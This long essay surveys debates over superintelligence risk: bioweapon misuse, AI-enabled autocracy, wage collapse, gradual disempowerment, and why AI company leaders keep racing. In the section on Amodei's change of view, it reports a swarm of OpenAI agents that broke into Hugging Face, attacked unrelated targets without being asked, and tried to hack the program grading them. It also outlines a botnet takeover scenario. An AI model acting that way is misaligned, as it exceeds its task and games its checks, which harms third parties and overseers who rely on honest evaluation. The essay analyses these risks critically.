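Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei argues that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but not the skill. There are exceptions, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An obedient AI with expert skills would help anyone who asked, so a lack of skill would no longer stop people who want to kill.

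As a hypothetical example, suppose one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and 30,000 people have the skill to do it. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. If AI gives the skill to 300 million people, the expected number rises to 300, although nobody has become more violent. If skilled people are less likely than others to have the motive, as Amodei believes, the increase is even larger.

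Amodei worries most about biology, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders are still organising tests and vaccines. He is more concerned about AI patiently guiding an ordinary person through a long process, the way technical support staff help someone fix a computer, than about AI reciting facts. He thinks cyberattacks are less likely to kill people and easier to defend against, though attackers have already used AI for them on a large scale.

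The largest public experiment on this question found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks relevant to making viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

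This result is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn amateurs into virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes doubling but not tripling, though the two sets of researchers may not have measured the same thing.

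The trial can show much less about later models. It ended in August 2025, and some of what held the participants back was AI error. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. They note that newer models built for biology make fewer of them, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, better advice does not give anyone manual skill, and the participants had two advantages that a real attacker might lack, a fully equipped laboratory and models without the usual safety filters.

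Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that people who could use AI this way might not want to. The work would take months, and the attacker might well catch the disease. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible. But he calls this lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because one exception among millions of people over several years would be enough.

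### Rulers who no longer need anyone

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the administration, and workers to produce something to tax. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a government that relies on human security forces cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits from, and the recruits can refuse orders. An army of obedient machines would remove both restraints.

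A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If the plot needs only ten people because machines do the rest, the chance is about 90%. Soldiers do not decide independently, and many join a coup because they expect others to, so large plots succeed more often than this suggests. But persuading ten people is still much easier than persuading a thousand.

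*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system, and some of them gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could secure his rule with an automated army and police force. It also warns that automated armies might make coups more likely, since insiders could plant instructions in the armies' control systems.

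Amodei thinks an AI-enabled autocracy could also read all electronic communications, compile a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, and give each citizen an AI companion that shapes their opinions over years. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that are competitive in AI, then about other undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies come next, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they could use their products to manipulate millions of customers.

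Other countries might deter a would-be conqueror with nuclear weapons. Amodei isn't sure this would work, because AI might find ways to locate submarines, and a takeover by propaganda and surveillance might never provide a clear moment to retaliate. Rival AI systems of similar capability could help. But even with a balance of power between countries, each government could still use its AI to repress its own people.

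This fear partly conflicts with the fear of losing control. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world assume that the system's operators can control it. Someone certain that nobody can control a superintelligence has little reason to fear that a dictator will control one. They might still fear a dictator with a weaker system that is capable enough to run an army but not to disobey.

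### Wages when machines do all the thinking

Business Today's *‘Father of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Davies (2025) reported that the concerns behind the call ranged from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. Hinton's signature does not show how he ranks these concerns, and the statement does not explain how people would become obsolete.

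Amodei first explains why machines have usually raised wages. If a machine does 90% of a job, a worker can spend all day on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. When machines take over nearly all of the job, people move to other work. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now, but the change did not cause mass unemployment. Some economists accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to be done.

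He replies that AI would also be able to do the new jobs. A farmer could take a factory job because a plough could not do it, but an AI that matches people's general cognitive abilities could do whatever work they moved to. People would not keep the last 10% of a job for long either, because developers collect examples of what a model does badly and train the next one on them. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

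Amodei may be wrong about the speed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recalled Amodei's forecast in early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. This largely came true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. Rising wages in the meantime would not refute him. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything, which makes the warning hard to test until late.

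The standard economic counter-argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can do in one hour either the bookkeeping that takes a person 100 hours or the tutoring that takes a person 10. Its advantage is greater in bookkeeping, so it makes sense for the AI to keep the books and for people to tutor.

The tutors' pay depends on the price of the AI's time. If an hour of AI time costs $1,000 because computing power is scarce and other customers want it, a school will pay a human tutor up to $100 an hour. If an hour of AI time costs $1, the school will pay at most 10 cents. Comparative advantage therefore gives people useful work but does not guarantee them a living wage. Amodei adds that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make hiring them pointless.

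An optimist can reasonably reply that computing power will stay scarce, since chips and electricity cost money. But that scarcity might force people to compete with AI companies for electricity and land. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this competition could make even necessities unaffordable.

Acemoglu's worry does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Fortune (2026) reported that he finds much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", and according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*, he still doubts that AI will advance as fast as its boosters claim. But he fears that it could do to office work what robots did to factories, only faster. He thinks AI needs to be redirected to complement people, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quoted him as saying that the current focus on AGI is, in all but name, "an agenda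 for displacing humans from meaningful work". In July 2026 he joined hundreds of economists and technology leaders in signing a statement, quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), that asks for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans".

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ridiculed the idea. He accepts that AI might have big effects and carry risks, but objects to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He is glad that nobody steered the steam engine, and he thinks the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, objected more narrowly that signing would associate him with policies the organisers had not yet announced.

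Cochrane has a point, because the signatories admit they do not know what is coming. But he objects to the remedy, government steering, and bad steering would not make wages more secure. His comparison also assumes that AI resembles the steam engine, which could not do the new jobs it created.

Workers would lose bargaining power as well as pay, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Similarly, Amodei thinks democracy ultimately depends on the population being needed to run the economy.

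### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues take this idea furthest. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without a coup, a rogue AI or a sudden leap in capability, in these steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human labour and thought.
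3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. Where an institution already profits from harming people, AI helps it do so more effectively.
5. The damage spreads. Companies enriched by AI lobby governments, for example, and governments use AI to shape public opinion.
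6. People can no longer influence what happens or command resources, and eventually they may not be able to get what they need to live.

Every AI system in this scenario might obey perfectly. A manager who asks for lower costs and a minister who asks for faster decisions would both get them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual systems is not enough.

Their main historical evidence is the "rentier state", a country whose government gets its money from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Such governments tend to be less responsive to their people. Norway is an exception, with a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the police, so Norway does not show what would happen if a government did not need its people at all.

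People might not notice the earlier stages, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. Losing influence would not by itself make people starve, however. That final step needs a further assumption, such as that AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy while governments fail to intervene.

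The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He says every feedback loop in their account makes things worse. He points out that people also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of AI could cause major social conflict before AI can replace anyone. The calls to ban superintelligence are already a reaction of this kind.

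Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to weaken it, because a country that restrains AI may fall behind one that does not. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but the upheaval he predicts instead is not very reassuring. Both sides underestimate how much timing matters. Strikes and mass protests work while companies and governments still need people, so resistance has to succeed before that need disappears.

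### Remedies that conflict

The obvious way to prevent misuse is to let only a few trusted organisations run the most capable models and to monitor everyone else. This conflicts with the obvious way to prevent a dictatorship, which is to give many people access so that no one has a monopoly. Amodei acknowledges the conflict and says that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

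How much access should be restricted probably depends on the field. In computer security, wide access also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. In biology, attackers have a greater advantage, so the case for restrictions is stronger.

Narrow restrictions concentrate less power than broad ones. Anthropic runs filters that block answers related to biological weapons, which on some models make up close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Competitors can save money by leaving such filters out, so Amodei thinks governments may have to intervene. The filters also do little about models that anyone can download and modify. Disease monitoring, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would give nobody extra power, but Amodei expects them to provide only limited protection.

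Amodei wants democracies to have better AI than autocracies so they can protect themselves from foreign dictators, but he admits that democratic governments could turn the same tools on their own citizens. He would therefore ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He also concedes that the need to stay ahead conflicts with taking time to build AI carefully.

Developers could instead train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier would. This would restore some of the restraint that human armies provide. But it would mean deliberately building a system that resists certain human commands, which is what people who fear loss of control want to avoid. Whoever decided which orders the system refuses would also have a great deal of power.

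Redistribution has a similar problem. Amodei favours progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, to support people who lose their income. But a year before his essay, Kulveit and colleagues warned that redistribution can weaken democracy, because citizens who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Giving people shares in AI companies instead might leave them more independent, but they would still need a government willing to enforce their property rights.

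## Company leaders who warn about superintelligence and keep building

Amodei, like the leaders of several other frontier developers, heads one of the companies he warns about. These leaders have had to explain why they are building something they think might end human civilisation, and they mostly give the same explanation.

These leaders start with the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he sees harm in delay. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, expects AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

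These leaders also think the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers affect the odds of disaster by choosing how carefully to train a model, how closely to look inside it, and whether to hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the idea that they are rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

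Finally, these leaders believe that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. Amodei writes that staying out of AI development either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

This last belief matters most, because building superintelligence now is urgent for a careful company only if a less careful one is about to build it. Otherwise, the benefits would justify building it eventually, but the importance of care would be reason to take decades.

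Critics have also attacked the second belief. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland can agree with Amodei that care matters and still think that no company can be careful enough while racing.

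### Sam Altman

In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line, the best known in the post. Altman thought the machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than malice, while pursuing some other goal.

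That May, he gave his reason for building it anyway in an email to Musk that became public through a lawsuit. He wrote that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Altman later argued, in the February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that people adapt better to a series of gradually improving systems than to the sudden arrival of one very powerful system. He also thought that building AGI early might slow the final rise in capability, because a new system would have fewer spare chips to use. OpenAI has since undermined this second argument by working to increase the supply of chips. In January 2025 it and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

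By June 2025, Sam Altman sounded much calmer. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started and that life so far was less strange than one might have expected. He still wanted developers to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

The incidents of 2026 changed Altman's tone again. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 12 September Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". Berkowitz reported that Altman had also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, on the grounds that it had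 too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

### Elon Musk

Musk's warnings have changed less than his conduct. In 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", and in 2024 he put the chance that it would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. Like Altman, he fears that people will lose control of AI that is much more intelligent than they are.

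Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google and left its board in 2018. He signed the pause letter of March 2023, but he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and he announced it in July. Berkowitz writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks the 2023 letter but fairly describes how he behaved afterwards. On 12 September 2026, Musk, who now heads xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right."

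According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he takes part in developing superintelligence because it would happen even without him. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said superintelligence would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

The belief that superintelligence will be built anyway is a weak reason to help build it. Even if Musk cannot prevent superintelligence by staying out, it doesn't follow that he makes it safer by taking part. He also needs a reason to think his systems will be safer than other people's. In 2023 he suggested that an AI trained to be as curious as possible about the universe would want to keep humanity around, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. But a curious AI could still treat people badly, just as scientists who find mice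 interesting keep them in cages.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has spent his career working towards AGI, which he compares to electricity or fire. He hopes for new drugs, cleaner energy and better materials, and eventually for a world in which resources no longer limit human progress. He can cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an existing benefit.

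In his July 2026 essay, he wrote that frontier models already cause cybersecurity problems and that biological and nuclear threats may follow. He also sees a need for safeguards to keep control of increasingly autonomous systems that improve themselves. He is confident that people can solve the technical problems, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he thinks they are not doing now. He blames a "commercial and geopolitical race" in which capability is outpacing understanding.

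Hassabis had said something similar at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. In a transcript published in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026), he says it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" so that society can get this right, but that slowing down would require coordination. Earlier in the conversation, he describes how he brought "intensity, focus, and startup mentality" back to Google's AI work, and says his teams are getting used to shipping models more quickly. The two statements are consistent if he thinks one company slowing down by itself would achieve nothing, but they also show how a leader who wants a slower race can help speed it up.

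Hassabis's view has shifted gradually. In 2025 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and in Davos he said his timeline was about the same. By July he thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and he wanted a US-led standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he gave up the job in August during a major restructuring. He now chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In September he wrote that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work.

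### Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI division. In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), he worried mainly that AI and synthetic biology would become so cheap and widespread that small groups could do enormous harm, and that governments might turn authoritarian trying to prevent it. He was impatient with talk of a machine takeover, and in September 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that discussion of existential risk had been "a completely bonkers distraction" from practical issues such as privacy and bias.

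In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. In the accompanying essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he asked how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, a question he had dismissed two years earlier. In December, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape its makers' control.

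He justifies building superintelligence by proposing to build a different kind. He wants systems with firm limits that solve particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or finding new sources of energy, rather than a highly autonomous, all-purpose system. A system that diagnoses disease very well but can do little else would be less dangerous than Amodei's "country of geniuses". But customers may prefer the more general system, and a company that refuses to sell one will then have to decide how much business it is willing to lose.

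### Leaders with milder warnings

Some leaders pursue superintelligence openly without saying that it might kill everyone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that he wanted to give everyone a personal one. He said it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to reduce the risks rigorously and be careful about which models it let people download. But he was more worried that others would direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. That September he said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but he thought being too slow was the greater risk. He was not one of the four leaders Berkowitz reported as supporting pacing.

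In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, described a three-stage route to superintelligence. In the last stage, AI systems improve themselves.

Leaders who think the main danger is reaching superintelligence late make it harder for others to slow down. A company can agree on a pace with rivals who share its fears, but these leaders don't have that reason to agree.

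### Dario Amodei

Amodei has given high estimates of the risk from AI since at least 2023, when he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. He has worried about the same harms throughout, including loss of control and misuse of AI, but he has changed his view on whether to slow down.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In Davos that month, he said AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, while Hassabis expected five to ten. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline, but that companies could not simply slow down to match it because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and nobody could easily enforce an agreement with them. He suggested gaining time by refusing to sell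 chips to China.

By June, Amodei was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding rules. His main reason was that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could hack well enough to threaten banks and infrastructure. He thought serious risks from AI autonomy might soon follow, but he warned against going further than the evidence supported. Three months later he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

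#### The two developments

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He says this is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks that without restraint, this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the systems, so developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

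The second is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the program grading them. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, since milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

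The break-in did little damage, but Amodei argues that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. Because capabilities are growing quickly, he worries that in six to twelve months "such a swarm" could be capable of taking over the entire internet by building a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that the agents would control and people would struggle to remove. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow after that if AI becomes more powerful without adequate safeguards.

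Amodei's warning is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is comparable to the costliest natural disasters and far short of human extinction. He also says that a swarm *could be capable* of a takeover, not that one will attempt it, and he gives no probability. Counting from September, his window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he is right.

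Amodei does not show how he arrived at six to twelve months. His forecast assumes that capabilities will keep growing at something like the recent rate, that developers will make little progress on misalignment in the meantime, and that defenders will fall behind attackers even though both can use the same models. Any of these assumptions may be wrong. ABC News reported that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, so the agents may have behaved worse than they would in ordinary use. But a developer has to worry about its least protected system, and the agents chose their targets themselves. Amodei is right to take the incident seriously even if his dates are too early.

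#### Why not in 2023?

Amodei still thinks that pausing in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

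This is a good argument about laboratory experiments, but other work could have started earlier. Governments did not need a dangerous model to train inspectors, write laws or work out how to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. In June Amodei himself worried that the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology. A pause in 2023 might have given governments time to catch up, though they might not have used it.

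Amodei still opposes stopping. In November he called it "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote in September that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can believe that a problem has a solution without knowing what it is. But Amodei has not said what evidence would make Anthropic stop, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to that point.

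### Why each company races

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, describe the companies as stuck in a collective-action problem, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. This can happen even to people who sincerely want to slow down. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace themselves or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each company considers the outcome, with A's number first.

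| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two companies both pace themselves, they build AI more safely and share the benefits. If only one races, it wins the market and decides how to build the technology, while the other gets nothing. If both race, both cut corners and neither gains a lead.

A's leader might reason as follows. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better by one point in both cases, so A races. B's leader reasons the same way, and both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Talking does not solve the problem, because each would gain by promising to pace and then breaking the promise.

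A government could solve this by fining any company that raced. If the fine were more than one point, both companies would do better to pace. If inspectors might miss a violation, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed one point, so a fine of 4 points works only if inspectors catch more than a quarter of violations. This is why Amodei calls placing outside evaluators inside the companies the key step for making promises verifiable.

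Fear of a disaster can also change the payoffs. Suppose A's leader believes that racing alone carries a 10% chance of a disaster, which A values at −10. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 that A gets if both pace. A now wants to pace if B does, but still wants to race if B races. If the other numbers stay the same, A should pace only if it is more than about 71% confident that B will too. Public statements like those of 12 September can raise that confidence, which makes them useful for leaders who believe their own warnings, but they do not restrain a leader who thinks the risk is negligible.

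Repetition also helps. If the companies face this choice with every new model and can see what the other did, each can threaten to race for ever once the other has raced. Breaking the agreement then gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so both should keep to it as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. This solution may fail if a company expects recursive self-improvement to put it permanently ahead in a single burst of progress, because later rounds would then no longer matter to it.

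Competition is the hardest condition to change. Two American companies that slow down together still lose if a Chinese company overtakes both. Amodei accepts this limit, and Berkowitz quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion in September 2026, telling reporters, "We can't pause", because the Chinese would not. But a six-month lead still leaves room to slow down by a few months, so Bessent's point is more an argument against a long pause, and for seeking an agreement with China, than an argument against slowing down at all.

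### Better us than them

The race explains why a company that is already competing finds it hard to slow down, but not why a careful person should start a new company, as many of these leaders did.

Suppose a careless company is on course to build superintelligence with a 30% chance of disaster. A careful company, whose risk would be only 10%, joins in and has an even chance of building it first. The overall risk falls to 20%, the average of the two. But the added competition also makes both companies rush more. If this adds 5 percentage points to each company's risk, the total is 25%, still below the original 30%. If it adds 15 points, the total is 35%, and the careful company has made disaster more likely by joining.

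The break-even point is the careful company's chance of winning multiplied by the difference in risk, which here is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. If its chance of winning is only one in ten, the break-even point falls to 2 points. A careful company with little chance of winning therefore has to avoid speeding up the race almost entirely. One with a good chance can speed it up somewhat without passing the break-even point, but is also much more likely to speed it up. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty, saying that Anthropic has more influence on its rivals when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

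He thinks Anthropic makes up for this through what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If imitation cut the careless company's risk from 30% to 24% in the example, the average would be 17%, and the careful company could add up to 13 percentage points of risk through hurry before it did net harm.

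Rivals could plausibly copy a company's safety practices when these require little sacrifice and attract good staff, as publishing safety research does. They are less likely to copy waiting, which requires the most sacrifice. A company that delays a model for six months may impress job applicants, but its rivals gain more by releasing their own models than by following its example.

Founders of several AI companies have used the same argument, that their company would be more careful than its rivals. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI so that Google would not be the first to develop advanced AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to build AI more safely. Musk later set up xAI as an alternative to OpenAI. Each founder may have been right that his company would be more careful, but each also added a competitor. After ChatGPT's release in late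 2022, Google declared an internal "code red" and merged its two main AI research groups within months. In late 2025, OpenAI declared its own code red in response to Google.

The field might still have moved quickly without these companies, since chips were improving and researchers were publishing their methods. Another careful company is most likely to reduce the risk if several others would reach superintelligence at about the same time without it, because it then does little to speed up the field. It also helps if the company shares its safety methods, keeps quiet about how it makes models more capable, and uses any lead to slow down. The company is most likely to increase the risk if it enters a small field, draws in investors who would otherwise have stayed away, and releases products that force its rivals to respond.

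Much also depends on who "they" are. Altman meant Google in 2015, and Amodei mainly means the Chinese Communist Party. The worry that an authoritarian state will build superintelligence first is a reason for democracies to have at least one careful developer near the front, but a much weaker reason for them to have four or five racing one another.

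## Researchers and executives who think the warnings are mistaken

Few of the people who reject the warnings think AI is harmless, and some of the best known expect machines to surpass people eventually. Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that current kinds of AI will not become superintelligent, which would mostly mean that the danger is further off. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the danger itself, arguing that people can keep control of AI even as it becomes far more capable. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, object that superintelligence gets attention that should go to people AI already harms. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor Marc Andreessen think fear of AI does more damage than AI does.

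Many researchers and executives who think the warnings are mistaken fit what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over much of people's work without ending or fundamentally reshaping civilisation. People who hold this view range from enthusiasts to pessimists.

### Whether language models are a dead end

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found the company AMI Labs. He thinks the industry is relying on the wrong technology. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the belief that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will reach human-level intelligence. In an April 2026 lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he called that belief "complete BS".

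LeCun wants to build AI around a "world model", which predicts what will happen after each action a system might take and so lets it plan. The model would learn from video, sound and other noisy data as well as text. To support this approach, he often compares what a child sees with what a large language model reads. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text in a large language model's training data, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read.

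The calculation is less persuasive than it looks, because most of what a child sees is repetitive, children who are born blind still grow up intelligent, and developers now train models on images and video too. LeCun's evidence from robots is better. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying at Davos in January that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code but "don't really deal with the real world", and that this is why nobody has domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. But the "country of geniuses" that Amodei describes has no bodies, and most of the harm he fears starts at a computer.

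LeCun and Marcus have both made predictions specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: a model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. Chatbots were answering such questions by 2023 |
| LeCun, 2023: the longer a language model's answer, the less likely it is to be right, and nobody can fix this | Wrong where something can check the answer |
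| Marcus, 2022: in 2029, AI will still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very unlikely to survive |
| Marcus, 2022: in 2029, AI will still be unable to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Still standing |
| Marcus, 2024: methods that rely on checking answers will help mathematics more than other fields | Holding up so far |

LeCun supported his 2023 prediction with a formula. It assumes that each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, so an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance.

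On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). On 21 November, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

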